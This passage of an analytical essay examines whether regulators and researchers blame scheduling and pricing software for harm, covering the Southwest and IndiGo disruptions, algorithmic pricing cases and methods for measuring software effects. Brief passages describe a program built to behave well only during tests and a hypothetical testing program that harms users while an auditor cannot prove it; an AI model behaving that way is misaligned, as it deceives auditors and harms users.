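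The violations concerned what happened after the cancellations. Callers couldn't get through to the airline, over a million passengers didn't receive prompt notice of flight changes, and thousands waited too long for refunds. Some of this involved software too, but not SkySolver. For example, a refund website discarded requests with a mistyped booking code without telling the passengers.

The U.S. Department of Transportation closed its inquiry into Southwest's scheduling to "obtain quick relief for the public". In a footnote to *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), the department states that it was not finding that Southwest "did, or did not, engage in unrealistic scheduling". Southwest admitted no violation. The order contains no finding on crew software, including SkySolver.

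Unrealistic scheduling is easier to prove when there is a record of the same flight running late month after month than when a schedule works until a rare storm. In a separate lawsuit, the U.S. Department of Transportation accused Southwest of failing to fix two flights that had been chronically delayed for five months in 2022.

Southwest owed only $35 million of the penalty in cash. The rest was credit: $72 million for vouchers it would give future passengers and $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given stranded ones. Two years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the cash because Southwest had invested $112.4 million in its operations center. The investment included new optimizers to help planes and crews recover from disruptions, so optimizers first entered the official record as part of the remedy.

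The department attributed Southwest's better performance to its investments, particularly this one. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest had risen from sixth in punctuality and eighth in completed flights in 2022 to third in both for the first nine months of 2025. But the 2022 ranking includes the December breakdown, while the 2025 ranking stops before the winter holidays. Southwest had also spent more than $1 billion on its operations since the breakdown, so the rankings can't show what the optimizers contributed.

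### IndiGo and the new rest rules

IndiGo's breakdown began with stricter limits on pilots' hours and night flying. India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced the limits in early 2024, and the last of them took effect in November 2025, according to The Wire (2026). From December 3 to 5, IndiGo canceled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. Patel, in *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December*, reports more than 4,200 cancellations from December 1 to 9.

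IndiGo blamed rostering gaps, underestimated crew needs, technology glitches, winter weather and crowded airports, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Board Forms Crisis Management Group After Flight Cancellations Row*. The DGCA appointed a committee of four officials to investigate. It also placed officials in IndiGo's head office to monitor crew working hours, deadheading and other data, according to The Week's *DGCA tightens grip on IndiGo with new oversight committee* (2025).

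The committee's full report is confidential, but the DGCA published a summary of its findings in January 2026. *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) lists the main causes as over-optimisation of operations, poor preparation for the new rules, deficiencies in "system software support" and weaknesses in the management structure. The rosters kept crews on duty for as long as possible and left little time to recover from delays. They also relied heavily on deadheading and swapping planes between flights. The press accounts of the summary don't identify the software or explain what was wrong with it.

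A separate government review concluded that IndiGo had enough pilots. In November, the airline employed 891 more than global standards require, according to Tripathi's *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos* (2025). Accuracy Shipping Limited's summary of that story, *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos, contents confidential*, includes the calculation. IndiGo needed 3,684 pilots for 307 planes with six two-pilot crews each, and it had 4,575.

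That surplus depends on the standard used. Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude* reports that, after the breakdown, IndiGo told the regulator it needed 2,280 captains and 2,050 first officers for February 2026. Measured against that total of 4,330 pilots, the November surplus would have been only 245. Even a large total doesn't guarantee that there are enough captains in the right city who can legally work at night.

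The review also found that pilots were flying only 55% of the 100 hours a month the rules allowed. This seems to conflict with the DGCA's finding, reported in Pune Now's *IndiGo Operations Stabilize Following December Crisis* (2026), that rosters were close to the legal limits. Both could be right, because duty hours include time not spent flying. A pilot who spends half a shift waiting or deadheading can reach the daily duty limit after little flying. If that was common at IndiGo, the roster was both tight and inefficient, which would point to poor planning rather than too few pilots.

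Other airlines had to follow the same rules. SpiceJet, a smaller competitor, added 100 flights to carry IndiGo's stranded passengers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* (2026). This suggests that the rules alone did not cause the breakdown, although a smaller airline's roster may have been easier to adjust.

### The competition case

In February 2026 the Competition Commission of India ordered an investigation into whether IndiGo had abused its dominant position. The Pioneer's *CCI orders detailed probe against IndiGo for unfair business practices* reports the commission's provisional view that the airline had withheld its services and created "an artificial scarcity" by canceling thousands of flights. The commission could reach that view without deciding whether a program or a manager had caused the cancellations.

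IndiGo carries about two-thirds of India's domestic passengers, and when it stopped flying, other airlines raised their fares. Wolters Kluwer reports that Air India charged nearly ₹60,000 (about $660) between Delhi and Mumbai before the government capped fares. IndiGo's roster harmed people who paid such prices even if they had never booked with the airline, and the count of 300,000 affected passengers probably leaves them out.

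IndiGo has offered commitments to end the case, including assembling a crisis group within 15 minutes of a large disruption, not overcharging passengers and temporarily giving up airport slots, according to IANS's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026). These measures apply once flights are being canceled, and they would not require larger buffers in the roster. They also exclude disruptions caused by "regulatory flying restrictions", a phrase that IndiGo might try to apply to future rest rules. The commission had not made a final decision by mid-August 2026, according to IANS's *CCI notifies new rules for commitment applications in antitrust cases* (2026).

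In its application, which appears in the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026), IndiGo calls the breakdown "a one-off event" with partly unforeseen causes and claims that the DGCA reached the same conclusion. This claim is hard to reconcile with the DGCA's published findings about planning and management. Outsiders can't check it against the DGCA's full report, which is confidential.

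### Who over-optimized

The DGCA's explanation of "over-optimisation" is mostly about management, although the term sounds like a description of software. The Tribune's *DGCA slaps 22 cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* quotes the DGCA's criticism of an "overriding focus on maximising utilisation" of crews, planes and the network, which reduced the buffers in the roster. Managers set that focus when they decide what a scheduling program should maximize and how much spare time it must leave.

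The DGCA also cautioned IndiGo's chief executive, Pieter Elbers, warned the chief operating officer and several other managers, and ordered the airline to remove the head of its operations control center from that job. Elbers later left the airline, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026).

This doesn't settle the software's role, because the DGCA listed deficient software support as a separate cause. The program may have applied the new rest rules incorrectly, failed to warn planners that a roster was fragile, or repaired rosters too slowly. The first would be a fault in the program or its setup, while the others might only mean that IndiGo had bought a tool without the functions it needed. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the program's settings and the rosters it produced. The committee may have had them, since it asked for more time to analyze "extensive data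 submitted by the airline", according to Business Today's *DGCA panel submits confidential report on IndiGo's mass flight disruptions* (2025).

Software can also make a bad target more harmful even when it works correctly. Planners who build rosters by hand can't find every saving, so they leave some slack by accident. A good optimizer removes much more of that slack. Managers who ask for maximum utilization and set the buffers too low are responsible for that choice, but the program may produce a tighter roster than their staff could have built by hand.

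Airlines can test a roster before they use it. Optym, another of Southwest's suppliers, describes a simulator that runs planned schedules under realistic conditions to measure how well they hold up. An investigator could use a similar tool to compare IndiGo's roster with one that had larger buffers and estimate what the missing slack cost.

### Why the inquiries ended differently

The US Department of Transportation's case against Southwest was about consumer protection. The department could prove late refunds and unanswered calls from Southwest's records without knowing why crews were in the wrong places. To prove that the schedule was unrealistic, it would have had to separate the schedule's effects from those of an exceptional storm. By settling, the department got money for passengers sooner but gave up the chance to find out whether the schedule was unrealistic.

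The DGCA regulates crew fatigue and airline operations, so its case centered on rosters. Its committee examined planning, rostering, management and software, according to Asianet Newsable's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.20 crore for December flight disruptions*. The Sunday Guardian reports that IndiGo had also broken specific rules, including a requirement to establish and effectively implement the new duty limits. The rule change had been announced far in advance, so IndiGo had a much weaker excuse than Southwest, which had faced a storm.

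The DGCA had its own reasons to blame IndiGo's planning, because it had written the rest rules and supervised the airline's preparations. Its order creating the committee already cited deficiencies in IndiGo's oversight and preparation, according to Rediff's *DGCA Exempts IndiGo Amid Flight Disruptions*. The aviation ministry later ordered an internal inquiry into the DGCA. The findings about IndiGo may well be correct, but the evidence others would need to judge the DGCA's work is still secret.

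India's regulator made broader findings than the US government but imposed a smaller penalty. It fined IndiGo ₹222 million (about $2.5 million) and required a ₹500 million bank guarantee, which the airline gets back as it completes reforms. Southwest paid $24 million in cash before the US government waived the rest of its penalty, and the government made no finding about how Southwest had scheduled its crews.

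## Why investigations seldom blame the software

US regulators settled with Southwest without making any finding about its crew software, while India's regulator listed deficient software support among the causes of IndiGo's breakdown. Two other airline inquiries, one American and one German, help explain why only some investigations mention software.

In 1993, after three years of heavy airline losses, Congress and President Clinton appointed a commission to recommend ways to restore the industry. It had 90 days and heard from more than 150 industry leaders and experts, according to *How to Restore the Airline Industry to Its Full Upright Position* (Bock, 1994). Bock lists six causes from the commission's report: recession, the Gulf War, a minimum tax that airlines owed even when they lost money, government regulation, the bankruptcy laws, and bad decisions by the airlines themselves. Revenue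 management software is not among them. Kahn, an economist who had headed the agency that regulated airlines under President Carter, reports in *Change, Challenge and Competition* that the commission did examine the computer reservation systems travel agents used, but concluded that they "required no action".

In late 2017, Lufthansa's fares jumped on some routes after its bankrupt rival Air Berlin stopped flying. Lufthansa said its automated booking system was responding to demand. The head of Germany's competition authority, Andreas Mundt, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms", according to The Local's *Watchdog accuses Lufthansa of price hikes in wake of Air Berlin bankruptcy* (2017). The aviation news service ch-aviation reports that the authority collected the prices of 56,064 tickets on 412 flights. Fares had risen by 25% to 30% on average, but the authority did not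 open a case.

| Case | Who investigated | What they had to decide | Main records | Did they name software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nessie | FTC | Did Amazon break competition law? | Amazon's internal figures | Yes, as an alleged cause |
| US airline losses, 1990–92 | National commission | How could the industry recover? | Expert briefings | Not as a cause |
| US fare wars, 1979–95 | Economists | What made the wars likely? | Ticket survey, economic data | Only in passing |
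| Airlines' shared fare system | Department of Justice | Did airlines agree on fares? | Fare filings, airline documents | Yes, but it was a communication system |
| US airline losses after 2000 | Economist | Why did airlines lose money? | Fares, traffic, costs | Only in passing |
| Lufthansa's fares | German competition authority | Were fares abusively high? | Ticket prices | Yes, without blaming it |
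| German fuel stations | Economists | Did pricing programs affect competition? | Pump prices | Yes, as a cause |
| Aprix | Brazilian competition authority | Did the program help stations collude? | Pump prices, later the source code | Yes, with no ruling on its effect |
| RealPage | Department of Justice | Did it restrain competition? | Company documents | Yes, as an alleged cause |
| Las Vegas hotels | Federal courts | Was there an illegal agreement? | The guests' complaint | Yes, with no ruling on its effect |
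| Yardi, California | State court | Did the program share confidential data? | Source code | Yes, and ruled for Yardi |
| Flash crash | SEC and CFTC | What happened? | Trading records | Yes, as a leading cause |
| Speed races | Researchers using a UK regulator's data | What do the races cost? | Exchange messages | Yes, as a cause |
| Southwest | Department of Transportation | Did Southwest treat passengers lawfully? | Call and refund records | Not the crew software |
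| IndiGo | Indian aviation regulator | Why did flights collapse? | Airline data | Yes, without identifying it |

### When software does get named

Investigators named a program or computer system in 11 of these 15 cases, so they omit software less often than people usually claim. Only four inquiries established that the software had done harm, and two of those were research studies.

In most of the 11 cases, someone suspected the software before the inquiry began. Aprix's maker had advertised what its program was for, renters and hotel guests sued over products they could name, and the fuel and trading researchers set out to measure the effects of programs. Lufthansa itself brought up its software. Investigators who started with a loss and worked back to its causes blamed software only in the flash crash and at IndiGo. Both events were sudden, and in both cases regulators with technical expertise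 could demand detailed records.

Many of these cases are known only because somebody suspected a program, so they can't show how often investigators overlook software. No systematic survey of post-mortems seems to have measured this, so the claim that investigations seldom blame software rests on selected cases. *FAIL* (2024), a large study of software failures in the news, found contributing factors within the software in 87% of them. But the study includes only failures that journalists had already reported as software failures, so it leaves out any that people blamed on something else.

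### Harm without a date

Databases of AI incidents show how slow harms go unrecorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the largest, with 1,460 and 9,218 incidents. A harm has to pass six filters to enter such a database. Somebody must detect it, recognize AI as a cause, record it and report it, and the report must then reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, fewer than 2 in 100 would get in.

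Mengesha and colleagues consider slow and diffuse harms among the least likely to be identified. In their hypothetical example, a credit-scoring program penalizes people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the company eventually replaces the program without anyone identifying the pattern.

Some databases exclude such harms by definition. One defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that harms without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in such databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that it probably undercounts slow harms such as growing dependence on AI.

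Spiral-down also gives nobody a reason to open an inquiry, because an airline's forecast may drift downward for five years without any visible failure. By contrast, Southwest and IndiGo stranded huge numbers of passengers within days, and regulators responded quickly.

Diffuse harm also often falls on individuals with little influence. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found tentative evidence in *From Incidents to Insights* that organizations harmed by AI get more substantial responses, such as formal investigations, than individual users do.

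### What investigators have to decide

Investigators can often finish their work without examining the software. The US regulator, for example, could punish Southwest for late refunds regardless of what had caused the cancellations. Early in the IndiGo disruption, India's aviation minister, Naidu, told parliament in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* that the ministry was supervising refunds and baggage tracing. India's aviation regulator later examined IndiGo's software too, because its committee had to find out why the flight schedule had collapsed.

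In price-fixing cases, the central issue is usually whether competitors agreed. The Las Vegas guests lost even though the court assumed that room rates had risen. Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, argues that US courts have made it increasingly hard to prove tacit agreements, which competitors reach without stating them. Fisher, a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, wants courts to ban shared pricing programs that keep prices above the competitive level. Judges would then need evidence of a program's effect on prices, which they often don't need now.

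Many cases also end before anyone has to decide what the software did. RealPage and the maker of Aprix both settled, as did the airlines that used the shared fare system. The public may never learn whether the accusations were true.

### Data that leave out the software

Economists can study an industry without proving that anyone broke the law, but they need something to compare. Suppose every airline installs the same faulty program in the same month, and each loses $10 a ticket because of it. Comparing the airlines with each other won't reveal the loss. Comparing them with their own earlier results is also unreliable if a recession starts that year.

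Revenue management was already in wide use among US airlines by the early 1990s, so anyone studying its effects then would have found it hard to find airlines without it for comparison. The German fuel study could compare stations with and without pricing programs because many had not adopted them.

Even when firms differ in their software, researchers may have no data on it. Morrison and Winston's model of fare wars had no variable for revenue management, and Borenstein's measure of demand could not distinguish underpriced seats from weak demand. Neither study could have identified the software as a cause, even if it was one.

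### Secret code and code that works

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that some vendors consider their programs trade secrets, so they refuse to let independent auditors examine them. Internal records can be just as hard to get. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that when developers keep their incident reports to themselves, outsiders can't analyze what went wrong.

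Regulators can demand such records, but others may still not see the results. Business Today reported that the IndiGo committee's full report is confidential. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), which reviews accident databases from several industries, found that reports in open databases tend to be less informative than those in closed ones. Analysts often close their reports with too little detail to support useful conclusions about causes.

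An investigator who gets the code may find nothing wrong with it. GE Digital said that Southwest's crew program had performed as designed, and the FTC alleges that Nessie succeeded in raising prices. In both cases, a search for programming errors could miss the harm. The California judge could use Yardi's code to decide whether the program shared confidential data, but the code alone could not show what rents would have been without the program.

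### Theories of dispersed responsibility

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, because harm would increasingly occur without anyone stepping forward to answer for it. Nissenbaum described four barriers, which Cooper and colleagues, with Nissenbaum as a co-author, later applied to machine learning:

- **Many hands:** so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused the harm.
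- **Bugs:** developers treat errors as an inevitable part of software.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the machine and stop looking for a responsible person.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies claim strong property rights over software but reject responsibility for the damage it does.

The argument rests on the theory that people are to blame for harm they cause by doing something faulty. When many people are involved, it is hard to tell who caused the harm, and when people dismiss an error as a bug, it is hard to say that anyone was at fault. An optimizer that works as intended is even harder to fit into this theory, because there may be no error.

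Southwest's breakdown is an example of the problem of many hands, since schedulers, managers, GE Digital and two separate programs all had some influence on the result. Cooper and colleagues describe this difficulty, in which programs depend on one another and no single person is responsible for all the decisions.

Nissenbaum worried that people would blame computers too readily, and compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A company can blame its software to excuse itself, as Lufthansa did, even when investigators pay little attention to the software because they want to know whether the company broke the law.

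The evidence for the four barriers is mostly philosophical argument and examples. One example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients at six sites in the 1980s. US regulators changed their reporting requirements for radiation equipment afterward, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a collection of teaching materials from the University of Texas. Those accidents had dates and identifiable victims, so they show that responsibility can be hard to assign even in conspicuous cases, but they provide little evidence about economic losses that nobody notices.

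Richards and colleagues' study of 962 AI incidents suggests that identifying a responsible company is often not enough to get an answer from it. The study did not find that companies responded more often when everyone knew who had built and used the system, as would be expected if the many-hands problem were the main obstacle. Many incidents at large technology companies that had both built and used the system drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes by unknown people led to the strongest demands for new laws. This evidence is weak because only 48 incidents had a recorded response and the database depends on news coverage.

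*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) applies a related idea to AI risks that affect a whole society. It sorts these risks by who is accountable, starting with whether any single group is primarily responsible for the technology. If no group is, it calls the risk "diffusion of responsibility". Its real-world example is the flash crash, in which programs from many companies interacted.

The flash crash supports Critch and Russell's claim that harm can occur without one responsible company, but it is a poor example of harm that goes unexplained, because regulators published a detailed report within five months. Prices began to recover within minutes, after an automatic halt in trading, and the exchanges later canceled only the most extreme trades, although Critch and Russell credit people with reversing the damage.

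Critch and Russell otherwise rely mainly on invented stories. In one, companies hand over their management to software, and the world changes so gradually that people struggle to organize against it. In another, a company's testing program learns to create problems for users that only the company's products can solve. An outside auditor can't understand the program well enough to prove anything, so the company continues. The auditor's failure is plausible, since Brazilian officials struggled to establish what pricing programs do, but Yardi's case shows that a court can sometimes get a clear answer from source code.

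The comparison with food safety is more useful for diffuse harm. Small amounts of lead in food can gradually damage people's mental health, even if nobody could notice the lead in a single meal. Regulators therefore test food, since they can't rely on the people who eat it to complain.

### The case that software was a minor cause

Investigators may also leave software out because other causes explain more. Air Berlin's collapse removed 100 planes and 60,000 seats a day, according to Lufthansa's statement in The Daily Star's *Airlines can't blame computer models for higher fares*. When flights fill faster, the cheap fares sell out sooner and customers who book late find only expensive ones, even if the airline changes neither its fares nor its software.

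The low-cost airline easyJet then started flying some of the routes, and by February 2018 fares on those routes had fallen to roughly their earlier level. If Lufthansa's software stayed the same throughout, it can't by itself explain both the rise and the fall, but the loss and return of competition can. The software could still have made the rise steeper than human staff would have.

Kahn makes a similar case about the US airline losses of 1990 to 1992, which he blames largely on debt. Mergers and takeovers paid for with borrowed money had added about $2 billion to airlines' annual debt payments. That comes to about $6 billion over three years, or 60% of the roughly $10 billion they lost. Kahn also blames the recession and the airlines' tendency to expand too much when demand is growing. An investigator who finds causes this large may see no need to add software to the list.

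Debt and software can each explain a large share of the same loss, because a loss is the difference between two much larger sums. For example, an imaginary airline with revenue of $100 million and costs of $104 million loses $4 million. If $3 million of those costs is interest on takeover debt, the debt explains 75% of the loss. If a better forecast from its software would have brought in another $2 million, the poor forecast explains 50%. The shares add up to 125% because removing both causes would turn the loss into a $1 million profit.

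Another argument for leaving software out is that blaming it may excuse the people who chose what it should maximize. The Bundeskartellamt (2018), Germany's competition authority, found that airlines set the parameters of their pricing software separately for each flight and manually enter events the system doesn't account for. It said using an algorithm does not relieve a company of responsibility. At IndiGo, managers had pursued maximum use of crews and planes, and blaming only the rostering program would have understated their responsibility.

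This is a good reason to look beyond the software, but not to ignore it. Managers can be fully responsible for a harm that their software made much larger. If an inquiry leaves the software out, the next managers may use the same program and settings and get the same result.

### How to tell a missed cause from a minor one

When an inquiry doesn't mention software, that is evidence the software mattered little only if investigators could have found a large effect. The US regulator made no finding on Southwest's crew software, so we can't infer from its inquiry how many cancellations the software caused. Brazil's economists compared the prices of Aprix's clients with those of other stations and found increases of around 1% or less. This is some evidence that any effect of the software was small, although the economists could not establish what caused the increases.

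Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating missing data as zero harm. They recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible estimate of a harm is more than 100 times the lowest. The same caution makes sense when nobody knows whether software caused most of a loss or almost none of it.

If software was an important cause that investigators missed, firms that use different software, or none, should have different results even when they face the same demand, costs and competition. Similar results would suggest that software was a minor cause. German fuel margins rose when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing programs but not when only one did, which is hard to explain if the software was unimportant. Lufthansa's fares seem to have followed changes in competition, so software was probably a smaller cause there. Such a comparison is missing for the US airline losses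 of the early 1990s and the 2000s, so it is too early to say whether software was an important cause of them.

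## What evidence would justify blaming the software

An investigator who suspects an optimizer has to ask whether it could cause such a loss, whether it did so here, and how much of the loss it caused. How strong the evidence should be depends on how the answers will be used.

### How sure an investigator should be

If an inquiry wrongly lists a program as a contributing factor, an engineer may waste a few weeks checking it. A wrong conviction can ruin someone's life. A sensible standard therefore requires more proof as the consequences become more serious:

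| Decision | Could it? | Did it here? | How much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the software as a contributing factor | A plausible mechanism | Evidence that the program was making the relevant decisions | Not necessary |
| Change a rule | Experiments, or evidence from other markets | A pattern across the market, even if doubts remain | A rough range, to compare with the cost of the rule |
| Award damages | The same as for a rule | More likely than not | An estimate for each group of victims |
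| Convict someone | Seldom the issue | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of what that person did | Not necessary for guilt |

A regulator can justify a new rule with weaker evidence than a court needs to award damages. Suppose economists see a 40% chance that a pricing program costs drivers €20 million a year and a 60% chance that it costs them nothing. A court shouldn't award damages on that evidence, because the program is probably harmless. But a rule that reliably prevented the harm would save drivers €8 million a year on average, so it would be worth having if it cost much less than that.

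Some laws already make distinctions like these. The CMA says it may be able to remedy coordination after a market investigation without establishing whether the businesses had reached an understanding. But it has to show that a company broke the law before it can fine the company up to 10% of its turnover. Brazil has an offense of "influencing the adoption of uniform commercial conduct", which CADE's investigators used against the maker of Aprix. Oliveira Neto explains that this offense doesn't require the same proof as a cartel.

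A case can also be easy to prove without any evidence about the software's effect. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and had used pricing software to carry out the deal.

### A fuel market with invented numbers

Imagine a country where pricing software has reached some towns but not others. Where every station adopts it, the average margin rises from 10 to 13 cents a liter. Elsewhere, it rises from 10 to 11 cents over the same period. An economist using difference-in-differences assumes that the adopting towns would have had the same 1-cent rise without the software:

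effect of the software = (13 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 2 cents a liter

If the adopting stations sell a billion liters a year, their customers pay an extra €20 million. A driver who buys 500 liters a year pays an extra €10, which is too little to justify calling a lawyer.

The economist can check the assumption against earlier years. If margins in the two groups of towns rose and fell together for a long time before adoption, they would probably have continued to do so without the software. This check can't rule out a shock that hit the adopting towns harder around the time of adoption, as the pandemic may have done to Aprix's clients in Brazil.

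Companies seldom all adopt a program on the same day, and staggered adoption can mislead an economist who ignores it. Suppose the software adds 1 cent to margins in its first year and 3 cents by its second, and nothing else changes:

| Average margin, cents a liter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns that adopt at the start of 2024 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Towns that adopt at the start of 2025 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

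In 2025 margins rise by 1 cent in the late towns and by 2 cents in the early ones. An economist who uses the early towns as the comparison group will conclude that the software lowers margins by 1 cent. Common statistical formulas that pool all towns and years can include comparisons like this without the user noticing. Economists can avoid this error by comparing adopters only with towns that haven't adopted yet. That works here for 2024, but by 2025 no such towns are left, so the economist can't measure the full 3 cents.

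Now suppose every station in the country adopts the software at once, and margins rise from 10 to 13 cents a liter everywhere. If 1 cent of the rise would have happened anyway, the software still costs drivers 2 cents a liter, and a driver still loses the same €10. But investigators can no longer show this by comparing stations with and without the software. The same margins would fit any effect from zero to 3 cents, which on a billion liters is a range from zero to €30 million.

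### Adoption rates and agreements

Economists can also use partial adoption to test whether companies that use the same vendor's program have an unlawful agreement (Harrington, 2026, *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*). If they do, economic theory predicts that their prices will be higher where more of their competitors use the program. Without an agreement, their average prices should not change with the adoption rate.

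A rising pattern would be good evidence that the program weakens competition, but weaker evidence of an agreement. The pattern might also come from programs that match each other's prices within minutes, or from sellers who push prices up by accident, like those in Baek and colleagues' model. A town's adoption rate may also be high because demand there is growing.

Other evidence of an agreement is less useful than it looks. Investigators have reason to be suspicious when a parts supplier discusses retail prices with competing stores, but a pricing vendor's job is to discuss prices with its clients. Renters and other plaintiffs have argued that no company would give a vendor its confidential data unless its competitors had promised to do the same. Harrington disagrees, because a company may share its data just to get better prices for itself.

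A program may still be at fault even if it is proven to forecast well. In Harrington's analysis, a vendor that provides a valuable service can add a larger collusive markup, because clients who reject its prices also lose its forecasts.

### Calculating the missing comparison

When no comparison group is left, economists can try to calculate what a competitive margin would have been. They start with a structural model, a set of equations for how customers choose and how sellers set prices. In a simple version, a station that raises its margin by 1 cent earns a cent more on every liter it still sells, but loses its whole margin on the liters it no longer sells. It has no reason to go further once the two amounts are equal:

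competitive margin = liters sold ÷ liters lost by adding 1 cent alone

Suppose a typical station sells 11,000 liters a day and would lose 1,000 liters a day if it raised its price by a cent and its competitors didn't. Its competitive margin is 11,000 divided by 1,000, or 11 cents. If its actual margin is 13 cents, the other 2 cents need an explanation. This gap can be measured even though every station in the country has the software.

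The estimated overcharge depends on the number of liters lost. If the true figure is 850 instead of 1,000, the competitive margin is 12.9 cents and the overcharge almost disappears. To estimate that figure, economists need each station's sales as well as public pump prices. They also need price changes unrelated to demand, such as those caused by a delivery problem at one station.

The result is also an estimate of the overcharge, not of the software's effect, which depends on what managers would have charged without the software.

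Economists can also run a pricing program in an estimated model of a market. Baek and colleagues ran a simple program in Calder-Wang and Kim's model of apartment demand. To learn what a particular vendor's program did, an investigator would need the program itself.

### Rerunning the program's decisions

If a company has kept its program's inputs, investigators can use log replay. They feed the recorded inputs into the version of the program that was running at the time and check that it produces the recorded prices. Then they change one thing and run it again. Suppose a program recommended a margin of 13 cents one morning, but recommends 11.5 cents when the investigators remove competitors' private data. The private data added 1.5 cents to that morning's recommendation.

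Replays might help in another Brazilian case. Oliveira Neto reports that in April 2026 CADE's investigators opened formal proceedings over identical or nearly identical fares at the airlines GOL and LATAM. Both airlines say they set their fares independently, and the case doesn't center on a shared software vendor. A replay could show whether GOL's program would have produced the same fares without information about LATAM's. Companies are generally allowed to follow competitors' public prices, so the result wouldn't settle the case, but it would rule out some explanations.

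A replay is most reliable for one decision at a time. If the station had charged less that morning, its competitors might have cut their own prices by the afternoon, and the recorded afternoon inputs would no longer apply. After a few steps, the investigators need a model of the market again. Crew scheduling is somewhat easier to replay because an airline's roster doesn't affect the storm, though it does affect where the crews are later.

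Investigators could instead test a program on invented inputs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object that a pricing program has far too many possible inputs to test and that invented inputs may not resemble real ones. A company could also write a program that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Recorded inputs are at least realistic, and if a company hands over a cleaned-up program, that program may fail to reproduce the recorded prices.

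A sudden, invented price cut by a competitor is a particularly informative input. Conjeaud and colleagues compared how trained and untrained programs reacted to such cuts in simulation. If only the trained programs cut their own prices for a while and then raise them again, they have probably learned to punish price cuts.

### Changing the software at random

The most direct way to measure what software does is to change it, or one of its settings, in randomly chosen places and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The two groups should then be alike, on average, in everything else. The airline that raised its lowest fares by 5% in randomly selected markets learned about its pricing this way.

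A trial at Gap, the US clothing chain, shows how much a company can learn from random assignment and how easily the role of software can stay unclear. Shop workers often get their hours only days ahead, and the hours change every week. In *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) tested whether stores could offer steadier hours without losing money. They randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago to new scheduling practices and kept the other 9 as a control group. The trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016.

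All 28 stores published schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they started. Gap had already introduced both rules across the country. The 19 stores also adopted these practices:

- Workers could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager.
- Managers tried to make shifts start and end at the same times each day.
- They tried to give each worker the same shifts from week to week.
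- A core group of part-time workers got a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.
- Some stores got extra staff at times when the researchers expected this to raise sales.

Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, compared the stores by their original group, whether or not their managers followed every practice. This prevents the more diligent managers from making the practices look better than they are.

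| Outcome | Effect of the new practices |
|---|---|
| Sales | +3.3% |
| Labor | −1.8% |
| Store productivity | +5.1% |

The earlier report put the increase in median sales at 7%, worth $2.9 million over 35 weeks, against about $31,200 for the extra staff. The 3.3% figure is probably safer, but it is still a large gain in an industry where, according to Williams and colleagues, companies often work hard for 1% or 2%. Workers rated their sleep 6% to 8% better, according to the research center WorkLife Law (2019), though the evidence on stress and money worries was mixed. Poor sleep among shop workers is a diffuse harm, and the trial could measure it without anyone having to complain.

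Williams and colleagues criticize scheduling software. They write that most scheduling programs descend from methods for scheduling machines in factories and leave out the hidden costs of instability. But the trial changed several management practices together and did not test the software separately, so it does not establish whether the software caused the unstable hours.

The researchers also found large causes outside the software. Changes in the number of customers explained only 30% of the weekly variation in payroll hours. Store managers blamed head office for much of the instability, citing inaccurate information about shipments, last-minute changes to promotions and visits by executives. The other 70% also includes whatever workers, store managers and the software contributed, so it can't all be attributed to head office. Still, a better program couldn't have produced a stable schedule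 for a promotion that head office moved at the last minute.

To isolate the software's effect, Gap could have combined the same practices with two versions of the scheduling program and again randomly assigned stores to one or the other.

A trial of pricing software would have to assign whole towns, because stations copy their neighbors. It would also need many of them. Suppose changes in margins vary from town to town with a standard deviation of 3 cents, and the true effect of the software is d cents. A standard formula gives the necessary size of each group:

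towns in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 2 cents takes about 36 towns in each group, and detecting one of half a cent takes about 565. A harm a quarter as large requires about sixteen times as many towns, so the smallest losses are the hardest to prove, even in a perfect experiment.

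Gap gave the researchers a seed grant and more than a year of internal data. A company under investigation has little reason to offer that much help. But when a regulator orders a vendor to change its program, it could require the change in a random half of the towns first and in the rest six months later. Some customers would wait longer for protection, but comparing the two groups would make it possible to measure the effect of the change.

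### Auditing for missed profits

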